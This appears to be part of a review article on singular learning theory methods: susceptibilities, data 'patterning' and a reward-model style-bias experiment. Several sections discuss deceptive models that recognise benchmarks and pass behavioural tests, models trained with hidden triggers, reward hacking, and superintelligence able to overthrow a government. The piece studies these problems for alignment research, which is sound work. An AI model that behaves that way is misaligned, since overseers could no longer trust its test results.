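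The plots also showed a structure that nobody had noticed before, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines, had separated from the body, and it later reattached as the fin. Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and those farther out generally have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The overall shape was similar in all four training runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread across many heads, but they cannot fully explain how it works.

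The fin could reflect the model's growing confidence that another space will follow, rather than a count of spaces, since another space is very likely after a long run. Researchers could test this by comparing runs of different lengths after which the model is equally confident. The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, which often splits a run of spaces into separate tokens.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

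Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 datasets, 780,000 in all, and measured the susceptibilities of 32 components. They subtracted each token's average across components to remove the uniform pattern, then linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar responses. Their algorithm searched for groups of tokens with many links inside the group and few to tokens outside it, and found 510.

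The clusters often separate uses of the same token:

| Token | One cluster | Another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| * | Multiplication | Emphasis in formatted text |
| ( | Start of a function's arguments | Start of a multiple-choice option |
| / | Fraction bar | Separator in a date |
| 00 | Minutes in a time | Byte in a hexadecimal number |

Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

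Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters in terms of modes, which are statistical patterns that link contexts to what follows them. Apart from a constant, a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, and the weights depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should have similar susceptibilities. But tokens can also cluster together because the model has not learned the difference between them. Nobody can compute the modes of real text in full, so any link between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

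### Evidence for the clusters

The simplest check is to read the examples in each cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled each cluster, and people reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fit more than 90% of their examples. This coherence does not show whether the model uses those themes, and it is easy to achieve when nearly all the examples in a cluster are the same token.

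Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a feature as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens they sampled from a cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they were fairly specific.

This agreement is encouraging because one method uses the network's activity and the other uses its response to changes in the weights. The comparison is still loose, partly because the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, as none were available for Pythia-14M. There were also about 98,000 features to choose from, and a feature that detects one punctuation mark could match a cluster of that mark. Applying the same rule to groups of identical tokens would show how much of the 50.8% comes from token identity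 alone.

Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect standard. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can function well even if its features aren't reproducible. An unmatched cluster might therefore be a discovery, an artifact, or a pattern that this particular autoencoder missed.

A further test replaced the posterior with random noise around the trained weights. If the loss landscape contributes nothing, the noise should work equally well.

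| Measure | Posterior samples | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Share of all tokens in clusters | 64% | 21% |
| Variance explained by the first component | 71% | 87% |

The noise version also failed to separate opening from closing quotation marks. The posterior evidently adds information, but this result doesn't show that the information goes beyond curvature. Without the loss to constrain them, the weights may also have moved farther in the noise version, making the comparison less fair. A stronger test would use noise that matches the curvature of the loss in each direction.

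Gordon and colleagues contrast their approach with a method by Michaud and colleagues that clusters tokens by the gradients of their losses. They say the two methods would be formally related if the loss landscape were not degenerate. Running both on the same tokens would therefore help show whether degeneracy, the distinctive concern of SLT, makes a practical difference.

All of these checks leave the model unchanged. To test a cluster by intervention, researchers could use its susceptibilities to predict which components matter for it, then remove those components. The model's predictions should worsen more for the cluster than for the same tokens in other roles. The closest existing evidence is from Wang and Murfet, who reweighted tokens identified using susceptibilities and changed how the induction circuit formed.

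*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises another concern, that the framework does not test whether a response is reproducible. A susceptibility is an average over posterior samples and does not measure what happens when training continues on altered data. Repeating the continued training several times would show whether the predicted response is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

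Larger models also gave fewer clusters. Gordon and colleagues found between 241 and 358 in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. The original 510 clusters remained more coherent than random groups under the larger models' susceptibilities. But larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so a method that finds fewer is missing some of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow.

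### Networks trained on physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested the approach outside language. They trained a transformer with 14.8 million parameters on 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Every grid percolated, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites ran from bottom to top. The researchers generated grids using a setting h, between 0.35 and 0.6, that controlled how likely each site was to be occupied, then discarded the grids without a path.

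Here the observable was the loss of the whole network, and the change in the data was a small change in h. Hitchcock and colleagues isolated the contribution to the susceptibility from critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible. This contribution was larger at low h, so they predicted that the network would learn percolation faster from low-h grids. When they retrained the network on different mixtures of grids, it learned faster with more low-h grids and slower with more high-h grids.

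This is a real test by intervention, and neither the loss nor the size of its gradient gave the same prediction. The dot product between two gradients came closer, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. However, a short calculation supports the same prediction. The network receives h as an input, and if it has learned to use h but has learned nothing about percolation, its loss at a critical site is −log h, which is 1.05 at h = 0.35 and 0.51 at h = 0.6. Learning about percolation can therefore reduce the loss at each critical site by more when h is low.

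The second experiment was closer to the work on attention heads. A transformer with 433,000 parameters learned to predict the motion of 64 particles in a box. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the loss would respond to data with stronger collisions, letting only the attention heads' weights vary. This susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that such data would raise the loss. It turned negative just as the network's predictions for colliding particles were improving rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no clear change.

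Restricting the observable to one type of component therefore revealed a change that the whole-network measurement did not show. The mechanism was already known, because the architecture lets particles exchange information only through attention. The error on colliding particles also showed the change directly. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the sampler's settings without reference to the susceptibilities, but they did not systematically test whether the results depend on those settings.

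### Finding what other tools have missed

The spacing fin is the best candidate for a discovery so far. To confirm it, researchers would need to explain what the model computes in the fin and predict what would happen if they disrupted it. For example, if the model counts spaces to track indentation in computer code, disrupting the count should cause indentation errors while leaving other predictions mostly intact. They would also need to show that sparse autoencoders, clustering by gradients and removing attention heads do not reveal the same structure with a similar amount of computation. Wang and colleagues noticed the fin first, but that doesn't show that other tools would have missed it.

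For alignment, finding a difference between two models that behave alike would be more relevant. One team could train pairs of models that give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but hide a rule in one model of each pair that changes its behavior on rare inputs. A second team, without access to those inputs, would have to identify the altered model from the response matrices. The language experiments so far have compared tokens within a model, or models of different sizes, so they don't show whether susceptibilities could be used to identify the altered model.

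## Choosing training data to select a solution

A susceptibility predicts how a small change in the training data would affect a model. Patterning, the program's main proposed intervention, reverses the calculation by starting from a desired change in the model and finding a reweighting of the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet introduced the method in January 2026. In small experiments, they used it to speed up or block the formation of a circuit, and to influence which of two rules a network learned.

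### From a target to training weights

Wang and colleagues lay out the procedure most explicitly:

1. Train a model and choose observables, such as its losses on several benchmarks.
2. Sample from the local posterior around the trained weights, and estimate the susceptibility of each observable to each training example. The results form a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each example.
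3. Write the desired change in the observables' posterior averages as a list of numbers, dμ.
4. Compute s = χ†dμ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.
5. Multiply the loss on example j by 1 + α·sⱼ, where α sets the strength of the intervention.
6. Train a new model on the reweighted data.

Training examples usually far outnumber observables, so many reweightings can produce the same change. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. If no reweighting produces exactly the desired change, the pseudo-inverse gives one that comes as close as possible.

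Suppose there are two observables and three training examples, and the rows of χ are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Extra weight on the first example raises the first observable, extra weight on the second raises the second, and extra weight on the third lowers both. The aim is to raise the first observable without changing the second, so dμ = (1, 0).

When the rows are independent, as here, χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix χχᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the inverse by dμ gives (2/3, −1/3), so s is 2/3 of the first row of χ minus 1/3 of the second:

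s = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

Multiplying χ by s gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for the first observable and −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 for the second, as intended. The entries of s add up to zero because susceptibilities compare each example with the average example, which makes every row of χ sum to zero. The total weight therefore stays the same. With α = 0.3, the three weights are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 3.

A simpler method would use only the first row, giving s = (1/2, 0, −1/2). That also raises the first observable by 1, but it raises the second by 1/2. The pseudo-inverse prevents this side effect, but only for observables included in the matrix.

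### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model in which Baker and colleagues had recovered the induction circuit. The second principal component of that model's response matrix pairs the circuit's heads with repeated phrases. When dμ matches the head side of such a pair, s is proportional to the token side, so they needed only each token's score on that component.

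Wang and Murfet scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They gave tokens with strongly negative scores, which tended to be in repeated phrases, a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. At each setting, they trained four new models for about 20,000 steps, going through the scored text several times.

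| Weight on repeated phrases | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance, first model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

The circuit responded as predicted, but removing repeated phrases from the loss also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original data, the model with ordinary weights had the lowest loss and the model with zero weights had the highest.

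These results show that the scores identify tokens that matter for the circuit, but not that susceptibilities are needed to find those tokens. An induction circuit continues repeated phrases, so it is unsurprising that training rarely produces one when it ignores errors on those phrases. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weights with a simple text search for repeated phrases. Lee and colleagues had already influenced the circuit's development by giving such phrases extra weight.

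A text search would also take much less compute. Wang and Murfet estimate that scoring the tokens took 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one sample), about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They suggest training a second model to predict the scores.

### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second experiment was closer to the alignment problem. It used the bracket task from Li and colleagues (2025), in which a network can fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting. The 200,000 training strings have up to 40 brackets each, and none combines equal numbers of opening and closing brackets with bad nesting. Strings of this kind serve as the test, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that only counts accepts them.

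The two observables are the excess losses near a nesting solution and near a counting solution. Up to a constant, their posterior averages are the LLC estimates for the two solutions. When losses are equal, the posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC. To favor nesting, dμ should therefore lower the first average and raise the second, so it is proportional to (−1, 1).

If the two rows of χ have equal length, s is proportional to the counting row minus the nesting row. Wang and Murfet call this difference the susceptibility gap. In the worked example, it is (−1, 1, 0), which changes the two observables by −1 and 1.

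Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 networks. They then compared the three networks with the highest test accuracy, which had learned nesting, with the three lowest, which had learned counting. Two kinds of string had especially large gaps:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". More of these should raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
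- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets are ahead in the running count for at least as long as opening brackets. More of these should raise the LLC of the counting solution.

Wang and Murfet replaced ordinary negative examples with newly generated strings of each kind, rather than applying s to the existing strings. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and used 15 of the earlier networks to check how the LLCs had changed.

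| Dataset | Change to the negative examples | Effect on the LLCs | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Remove 36,600; add 18,300 new strings twice each | Nesting rose, counting barely changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Remove 67,100; add 19,000 new strings four times each | Both fell, nesting by much more | 0.497 |

The result with "almost nested" strings is impressive because all 100 networks learned to count, even though every training string still fitted both rules, and the LLCs changed as predicted. However, counting is the wrong rule for anyone who wants proper nesting. The effect was weaker when the aim was nesting, and the networks still accepted about half of the badly nested test strings on average. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare "almost nested" strings are. Only about 500 in 100,000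 random strings are "almost nested", compared with 3,700 that are "almost equal", so adding "almost nested" strings changes the data more.

The "almost equal" strings also worked for an unintended reason. They were meant to make counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear prediction. The choice of strings may also have contributed. The strings with the most extreme gaps in this direction were properly nested, but Wang and Murfet found them hard to interpret, so they used negative examples that were almost as extreme.

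Another possible cause is that the susceptibility is not exactly the rate of change of the LLC. It measures how the average of the original excess loss changes, whereas the LLC on new data depends on the new loss. Suppose the excess loss is w² on the original data and 1.1·w² on the new data. The new posterior is narrower, so the average of w² falls by about 9%, but the LLC is 1/2 in both cases.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with strings chosen another way, such as those with the highest loss early in training. Near misses are an obvious way to make a classification task harder. Wang and Murfet also needed the excluded strings to tell which rule each network had learned. A developer who had those strings could label them correctly and add them to the training data, which would directly rule out counting.

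### Errors in the inverse

Patterning assumes that the model responds in proportion to the change in the data. This is only reliable for small changes, and multiplying a token's weight by four or replacing most of the negative examples is not small. In practice, researchers use the theory to choose the direction of the change, then find a suitable strength by retraining at several values of α. If α is too large, some weights become negative, and training then rewards higher loss on those examples. In the worked example, this happens when α exceeds 3.

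Even for small changes, s can be wrong because researchers have to estimate χ. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, warn that the pseudo-inverse of an estimated matrix can be a poor estimate of the true pseudo-inverse. The singular values of χ measure how strongly patterns in the data affect patterns in the observables. The pseudo-inverse divides by these values, σ, so small errors in small values become large errors in s. Elliott and Murfet recommend ridge regularization, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a constant the researcher chooses, not the learning coefficient. The table uses λ = 0.01.

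| Singular value, σ | Pseudo-inverse factor | Ridge factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

If the true value is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the pseudo-inverse doubles that part of s, but the ridge factor only changes from 5 to 4. The error is worst when the true value is zero, meaning no reweighting can produce that part of the target. The correct factor is then zero, but if noise makes the estimate 0.01, the pseudo-inverse uses a factor of 100. Ridge regularization avoids such large factors but introduces a bias, since it also halves the correct factor of 10 when the true value is 0.1.

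A companion paper by Elliott and Murfet (2026), *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proves that the estimated susceptibilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, if the inverse temperature β falls slowly enough. The proof assumes exact samples from the posterior, so it does not cover the errors that SGLD introduces. The January experiments did not test how much these errors matter for the inverse, because one used a single principal component and the other used the gap between two rows. Wang and colleagues later applied the computed weights directly to a reward model.

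### From a local posterior to a new training run

The samples used to estimate χ are slightly altered copies of a trained network, but the new model starts training from different weights and may end up far from that network. Patterning therefore assumes that the response near the old solution predicts the result of retraining. Wang and Murfet count their results as further evidence that SGD finds solutions the posterior favors. The bracket results support this, but only in small networks where researchers already had examples of both solutions. A developer with one language model has no samples from the region around a solution that training has not found.

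Observables tied to particular components also may not carry over from one training run to another. In the 3-million-parameter language model, different heads formed the induction circuit in different runs, so a target set for one head in the old model might apply to a head with a different role in the new one. Wang and Murfet could still check their result because they had a separate test for induction heads, based on where the heads attend, but there may be no such test for an unfamiliar circuit.

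### Targets for honesty and deception

Patterning also needs observables that capture the property developers care about. These are easiest to specify when a test can vary that property and keep everything else fixed. For style bias, a benchmark can present the same answer with and without formatting. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy and reward hacking to be harder to specify because they are more entangled with signs of real quality.

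Honesty may be even harder to select for. If the observable is the loss on a benchmark of truthful answers, a deceptive model that recognizes the benchmark would also do well. Reweighting the training data to lower that loss could therefore make the model better at recognizing tests instead of more honest.

Wang and Murfet propose setting a target for the model's internal structure instead. Their example for honesty is "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". But an honest model also has to respond to such patterns, such as when warning a user about a scam. The target would have to distinguish understanding deception from practicing it, and they do not give an observable that does.

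In the bracket task, the researchers avoided this difficulty by measuring susceptibilities in networks known to use each rule. Doing the same here would require an honest model and a deceptive one that fit the training data equally well. A developer who could reliably tell these apart would already have solved much of the problem.

Wang and Murfet suggest studying known cases of misalignment and collecting their structural signatures. Researchers could create such cases deliberately, such as by training models with hidden triggers, but deception that arises during ordinary training might have a different signature. Even a correct signature could be a poor target for retraining, which might remove it but leave the deception in a form that the chosen observables don't detect.

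## A test on a 9-billion-parameter reward model

Wang and colleagues first tested patterning in practice on style bias, which is much easier to specify than deception. A reward model with this bias gives higher scores to longer or more heavily formatted answers, even when they are wrong. In open preference datasets, the longer of two responses is preferred 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models trained on such data turn this mild tendency into a strong one. Language models trained against those reward models readily exploit it.

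### How RM-Bench measures style bias

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scores three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which mentions quantum superposition, gets 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66, above the correct one.

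Their benchmark, RM-Bench, has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

| Split | Which response is longer or more formatted |
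|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one |
| Normal | Neither, since both have the same style |
| Hard | The incorrect one |

A reward model that always preferred the plainer response would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy. A gain on Hard is therefore useful only if accuracy on Easy and Normal doesn't fall much. Normal is the best measure of how well the model judges content.

### Reweighting 74,508 preference pairs

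Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on a public dataset of preference pairs. They removed 2,504 pairs that a processing error had made identical, which left 74,508. If the preferred response scores r⁺ and the other r⁻, the loss on the pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the logistic function. For the correct explanation of the cat against the longer wrong one, r⁺ − r⁻ is −0.18 and the loss is 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both responses equally.

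The observables were the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. From 400 posterior draws, the researchers estimated how extra weight on each training pair would change each loss. Their target was dμ = (2, −1, −2), a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Raising the loss on Easy makes sense because a biased model gets some of those comparisons right only by relying on style.

The pseudo-inverse then gave each pair a weight. The weight was negative for 5.3% of the pairs, so the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, which trained the model to prefer the response the dataset had rejected. They trained models on the original and reweighted data, with five random seeds for each.

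| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Reweighted data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 |

The gain on Hard has a standard error of 1.2 points, so random variation between seeds doesn't explain it. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. But the model got no better at judging content. Its accuracy on Normal fell slightly, even though the target included a lower loss there.

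### Large gains in chat, none in code

The averages combine very different results from different domains. RM-Bench divides its safety prompts into harmful requests, for which the model should score a refusal higher than an answer, and harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

| Domain | Easy, original | Easy, reweighted | Hard, original | Hard, reweighted |
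|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 73.2 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 | 92.8 | 96.9 | 99.8 |
| Harmless requests | 96.3 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |

In chat, the gap between the Easy and Hard scores disappeared. Both are still about 9 points below the Normal score of 74.3, so style probably still affects some comparisons, though no longer in a consistent direction.

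In code, the gap was 44 points both before and after the intervention. Length probably explains part of this. Correct chat answers in RM-Bench average 40 tokens in the short style and 423 in the formatted style, whereas correct code answers average 503 and 664. Because the difference in length is much smaller in code, correcting for length should have less effect there. Patterning mostly corrected for length, since its weights had almost no correlation with lists or headings among training pairs with responses of similar length. The bias in code presumably depends on formatting, or on something else that these weights didn't correct for.

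The result on harmful requests should worry a safety team, even though it looks minor in the table. When the refusal was longer or more heavily formatted than the harmful answer, the reweighted model preferred the harmful answer in 7.2% of comparisons, eight times the original model's rate of 0.9%.

### Tracing a failure to 2,112 training pairs

The worst side effect was on harmless requests, where accuracy on Easy fell by 44.1 points, to about chance. For these requests, the correct response is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. Wang and colleagues suspected that patterning had downweighted training pairs of the same kind, so they searched the dataset for refusals and compared the weights.

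| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.966 |
| Rejected response is a refusal, preferred one is not | 3,466 | 0.514 |
| The same, with the preferred response over twice as long | 2,112 | 0.270 |
| No refusal rejected, preferred response over twice as long | 10,153 | 0.560 |

The 2,112 pairs in the third row had by far the lowest average weight. Comparing them with the last row suggests that length accounts for about 60% of the reduction, and the rest is specific to refusals. About 577 of the 2,112 pairs, more than a quarter, had negative weights, so the retraining taught the model to prefer a refusal to an answer on those pairs.

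To test the explanation, the researchers set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained five more models. The loss of accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3 on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. The overall gain on Hard stayed about the same, at 14.6 points, and so did the loss on RewardBench 2.

This is the most useful part of the experiment for safety work. A developer could see that an intervention had gone wrong, find a small class of training data behind most of the damage, and repair it without losing the benefit. Susceptibilities account for only part of this result, though. The researchers guessed the class of pairs by thinking about length and refusals, then used the weights to check the guess. Any method that gives each training pair a weight would allow the same check. A control that reset 2,112 other heavily downweighted pairs would have made the ablation more convincing.

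### A separate target for each domain

Another way to avoid the side effect is to include it in the target. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with fifteen observables, one for each of the Easy, Normal and Hard splits in each of the five domains. The new target was to raise the loss on Easy, lower it on Hard by the same amount and hold it fixed on Normal in every domain.

Accuracy on harmless requests now fell by only 1.7 points on Easy. Overall accuracy on Hard rose by 10.2 points, less than before, and the RM-Bench average rose by 1.7. The gain in code was still only 2.1 points, within the noise. But the drop on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3. One would expect this pattern if the weights had begun to fit RM-Bench itself, the benchmark used to build the finer target.

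The new weights were also more drastic and swapped 18.1% of labels. They were low for a group of 22,624 pairs, 30% of the dataset, in which the preferred answers came from a model trained to follow instructions and the rejected ones from a model without that training. The researchers estimated that giving these pairs more weight would reduce most of the RM-Bench losses. Patterning downweighted them because they helped on Easy more than on Hard. Downweighting useful data like this may have contributed to the drop on RewardBench 2. More encouragingly, the weights were high on average for a set of 8,304 pairs that other researchers had built to counter style bias.

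### Simpler corrections

Since the first set of weights mostly corrected for length, Wang and colleagues also tested weights that depended only on how many more words the preferred response had. The Hard score rose by 30.0 points, but the Easy score fell by 41.3 and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4. They conclude that a trivial correction for length does not work as well as patterning.

Wang and colleagues made the length-only method so strong that the comparison is unfair to it. A pair whose preferred response was one standard deviation longer than average got a weight of about −1.5, so the model learned the opposite preference with more than the usual weight. They chose patterning's strength by trying several values, but tried only one for the length-only method, in a single training run. If the length-only method's effects shrank in proportion, a version weak enough to gain only 12.2 points,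 as patterning did in the matching run, would lose about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, while patterning lost 13.6 and 1.5. That favors patterning, but side effects often shrink faster than the intended effect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some other strength might work better. Testing several would take a few training runs and no posterior sampling.

SteerRM, which they treat as the closest method to their own, works on a reward model that has already been trained. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, generate 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They find the ten sparse autoencoder features that respond most strongly and consistently to the Markdown, and set those features to zero whenever the model scores an answer. Across six reward models, this raised the Hard score by an average of 7.3 points and lowered the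 Easy score by 5.1.

The largest gain in SteerRM's main results was 10.3 points. With pairs taken from RM-Bench instead, one model gained 13.2 points on Hard, lost 6.9 on Easy and improved by 2.0 overall. This second result is the fairer comparison with patterning, because patterning also used RM-Bench to construct its intervention. The difference between the two methods' gains on Hard is then within the margin of error, and SteerRM lost half as much on Easy as patterning did. However, nobody has run both methods on the same reward model, and they correct partly different things, since SteerRM targets formatting and patterning mostly affected length.

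SteerRM also needs far less compute if someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder for the model. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200s, which are high-end data center GPUs, and each new target requires retraining.

A still simpler method changes only the final layer, which converts the reward model's internal activity into a score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, estimate how that activity varies with attributes such as length and confidence, then reduce the score's dependence on them. Hard rose by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models, and by 13.0 in the best case. They also trained language models against an edited reward model, and found less padding and sycophancy at about the same quality. Wang and colleagues did not train a language model against their patterned reward model, so it isn't known whether patterning a reward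 model improves the language model trained with it. The language model might exploit some other bias instead, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Reusing the weights on other models

Patterning's heavy use of compute would matter less if developers could calculate the weights once and reuse them. Wang and colleagues trained three other models on the data with the weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B under the three-observable target.

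| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked well on both Gemma models, including one three times as large as the original. On Llama, the gain on Hard was less than two standard errors from zero. This is puzzling, because downweighting pairs with long preferred responses should reduce length bias in almost any model. The training settings differed, but they also differed between the Gemma models. Developers can't yet assume that weights computed on one model family will help another.

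### Limits of the evidence

The main problem is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. They computed the weights from the model's losses on the same 1,327 prompts they used for the final scores, and they chose the target and its strength by looking at those scores. Three observables leave little room to fit individual prompts, but the gain could still be smaller on new ones. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they also consulted it while tuning. They could easily have improved the test by computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half.

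The intervention was also far too strong for the linear theory behind it. To first order, the weights should change the three losses by αβ·dμ. With α = 250 and β = 300/74,508, the product αβ is about 1, so the prescribed changes are roughly +2, −1 and −2. A loss cannot fall below zero, and guessing gives a loss of only 0.69, so changes of this size are mostly impossible. Wang and colleagues say they found empirically that the computed direction is useful at this strength, and that this does not follow from the theory.

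Swapping labels also departs from the theory, because it produces a gradient e^f times as large as a true negative weight would, where f is the model's current score difference between the two responses. At f = 2, the gradient is 7.4 times as large as the formula prescribes. The researchers call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a principled alternative. They also used the plain pseudo-inverse and did not investigate whether ridge regularization would change the results.

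No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. All three researchers work at Resolution, which Murfet co-founded, and a test by a group without a stake in the program would be stronger evidence.

### Style bias as a litmus test

Wang and colleagues call style bias a litmus test for alignment, but style bias is so trivial that a method's failure on it is much more informative than its success. Patterning passed the test in chat but failed it in code, and methods unrelated to SLT also reduced the bias.

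Style bias is also an unusually easy case. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) divides reward-model biases into two groups. Simple linear corrections work on the first group, which covers biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. They work poorly on the second, which covers sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. A method that corrected the second group would be better evidence of progress on alignment.

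More importantly, the observables in this experiment were all losses on a behavioral benchmark, so it offers no evidence about a deceptive model that passes every such benchmark. It does show that reweighting existing data can shift a known, measurable fault in a fairly large model. Developers need to check each domain for side effects, though, because a change aimed at style also altered the model's preferences on safety prompts.

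Very little of the result depends on SLT. Computing the weights, like computing the BIF, requires only posterior samples and the covariance identity. Wang and colleagues themselves write that one can read patterning as data curation with influence functions, applied to a posterior instead of a single network. Ji and colleagues point out that nobody had separated the estimates from ordinary curvature at this scale.

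A comparison with classical influence functions could settle much of the question of whether SLT contributed to this result. For the three-observable target, influence functions need only the curvature-adjusted gradients of three average losses and one gradient for each of the 74,508 training pairs. Posterior sampling needed the loss on every pair at each of 400 draws, or about 30 million evaluations. If weights from damped influence functions gave the same accuracy after retraining, the result would be evidence for reweighting data by influence, with no added contribution from SLT. If they did clearly worse, that would be the first sign at this scale that the posterior captures something useful that curvature misses.

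## Whether results can arrive in time

Even if SLT can do what its proponents hope, the work may take too long. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI companies are steadily collecting data on tasks that need judgment, so models should soon get good at those too. He conceded that superintelligence could take ten years. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows.

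The program has moved slowly by comparison. In February 2025, Timaeus aimed to make frontier models demonstrably safer within a year. The first practical test of patterning came nineteen months later, on a reward model with 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

Estimating the susceptibilities for that reward model took about 2,000 GPU hours. If GPU time grew in proportion to model size, a frontier model with 900 billion parameters would need 200,000 hours, or about eight days on 1,000 GPUs, which an AI company could afford. But nobody knows whether the method would still work at that scale, and finding out would require access to such a model and several rounds of retraining. Resolution plans low- and medium-scale experiments and no large training runs, so it would need an AI company's help.

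### Resolution's bet on automation

To get results in time, the proponents plan to have AI systems do much of the research. In June 2026, Timaeus researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit for this purpose. They first named it Sequent, the name Clark reported in *Import AI 461*, and later renamed it Resolution. Its founders, who include Irving, Murfet, Hoogland and Jacob Pfau, want a staff of 40 to 80 within two years.

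Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that is its only funder so far. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution will spend much of the money on running AI models because it expects most of its impact to come from automation.

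The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they are funding several, including SLT, scalable oversight, and the study of the personas that language models adopt. If five independent approaches each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 41%. But the approaches are not fully independent, because they would all fail if superintelligence arrived before any of them was ready.

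### Why theory might be easier to automate

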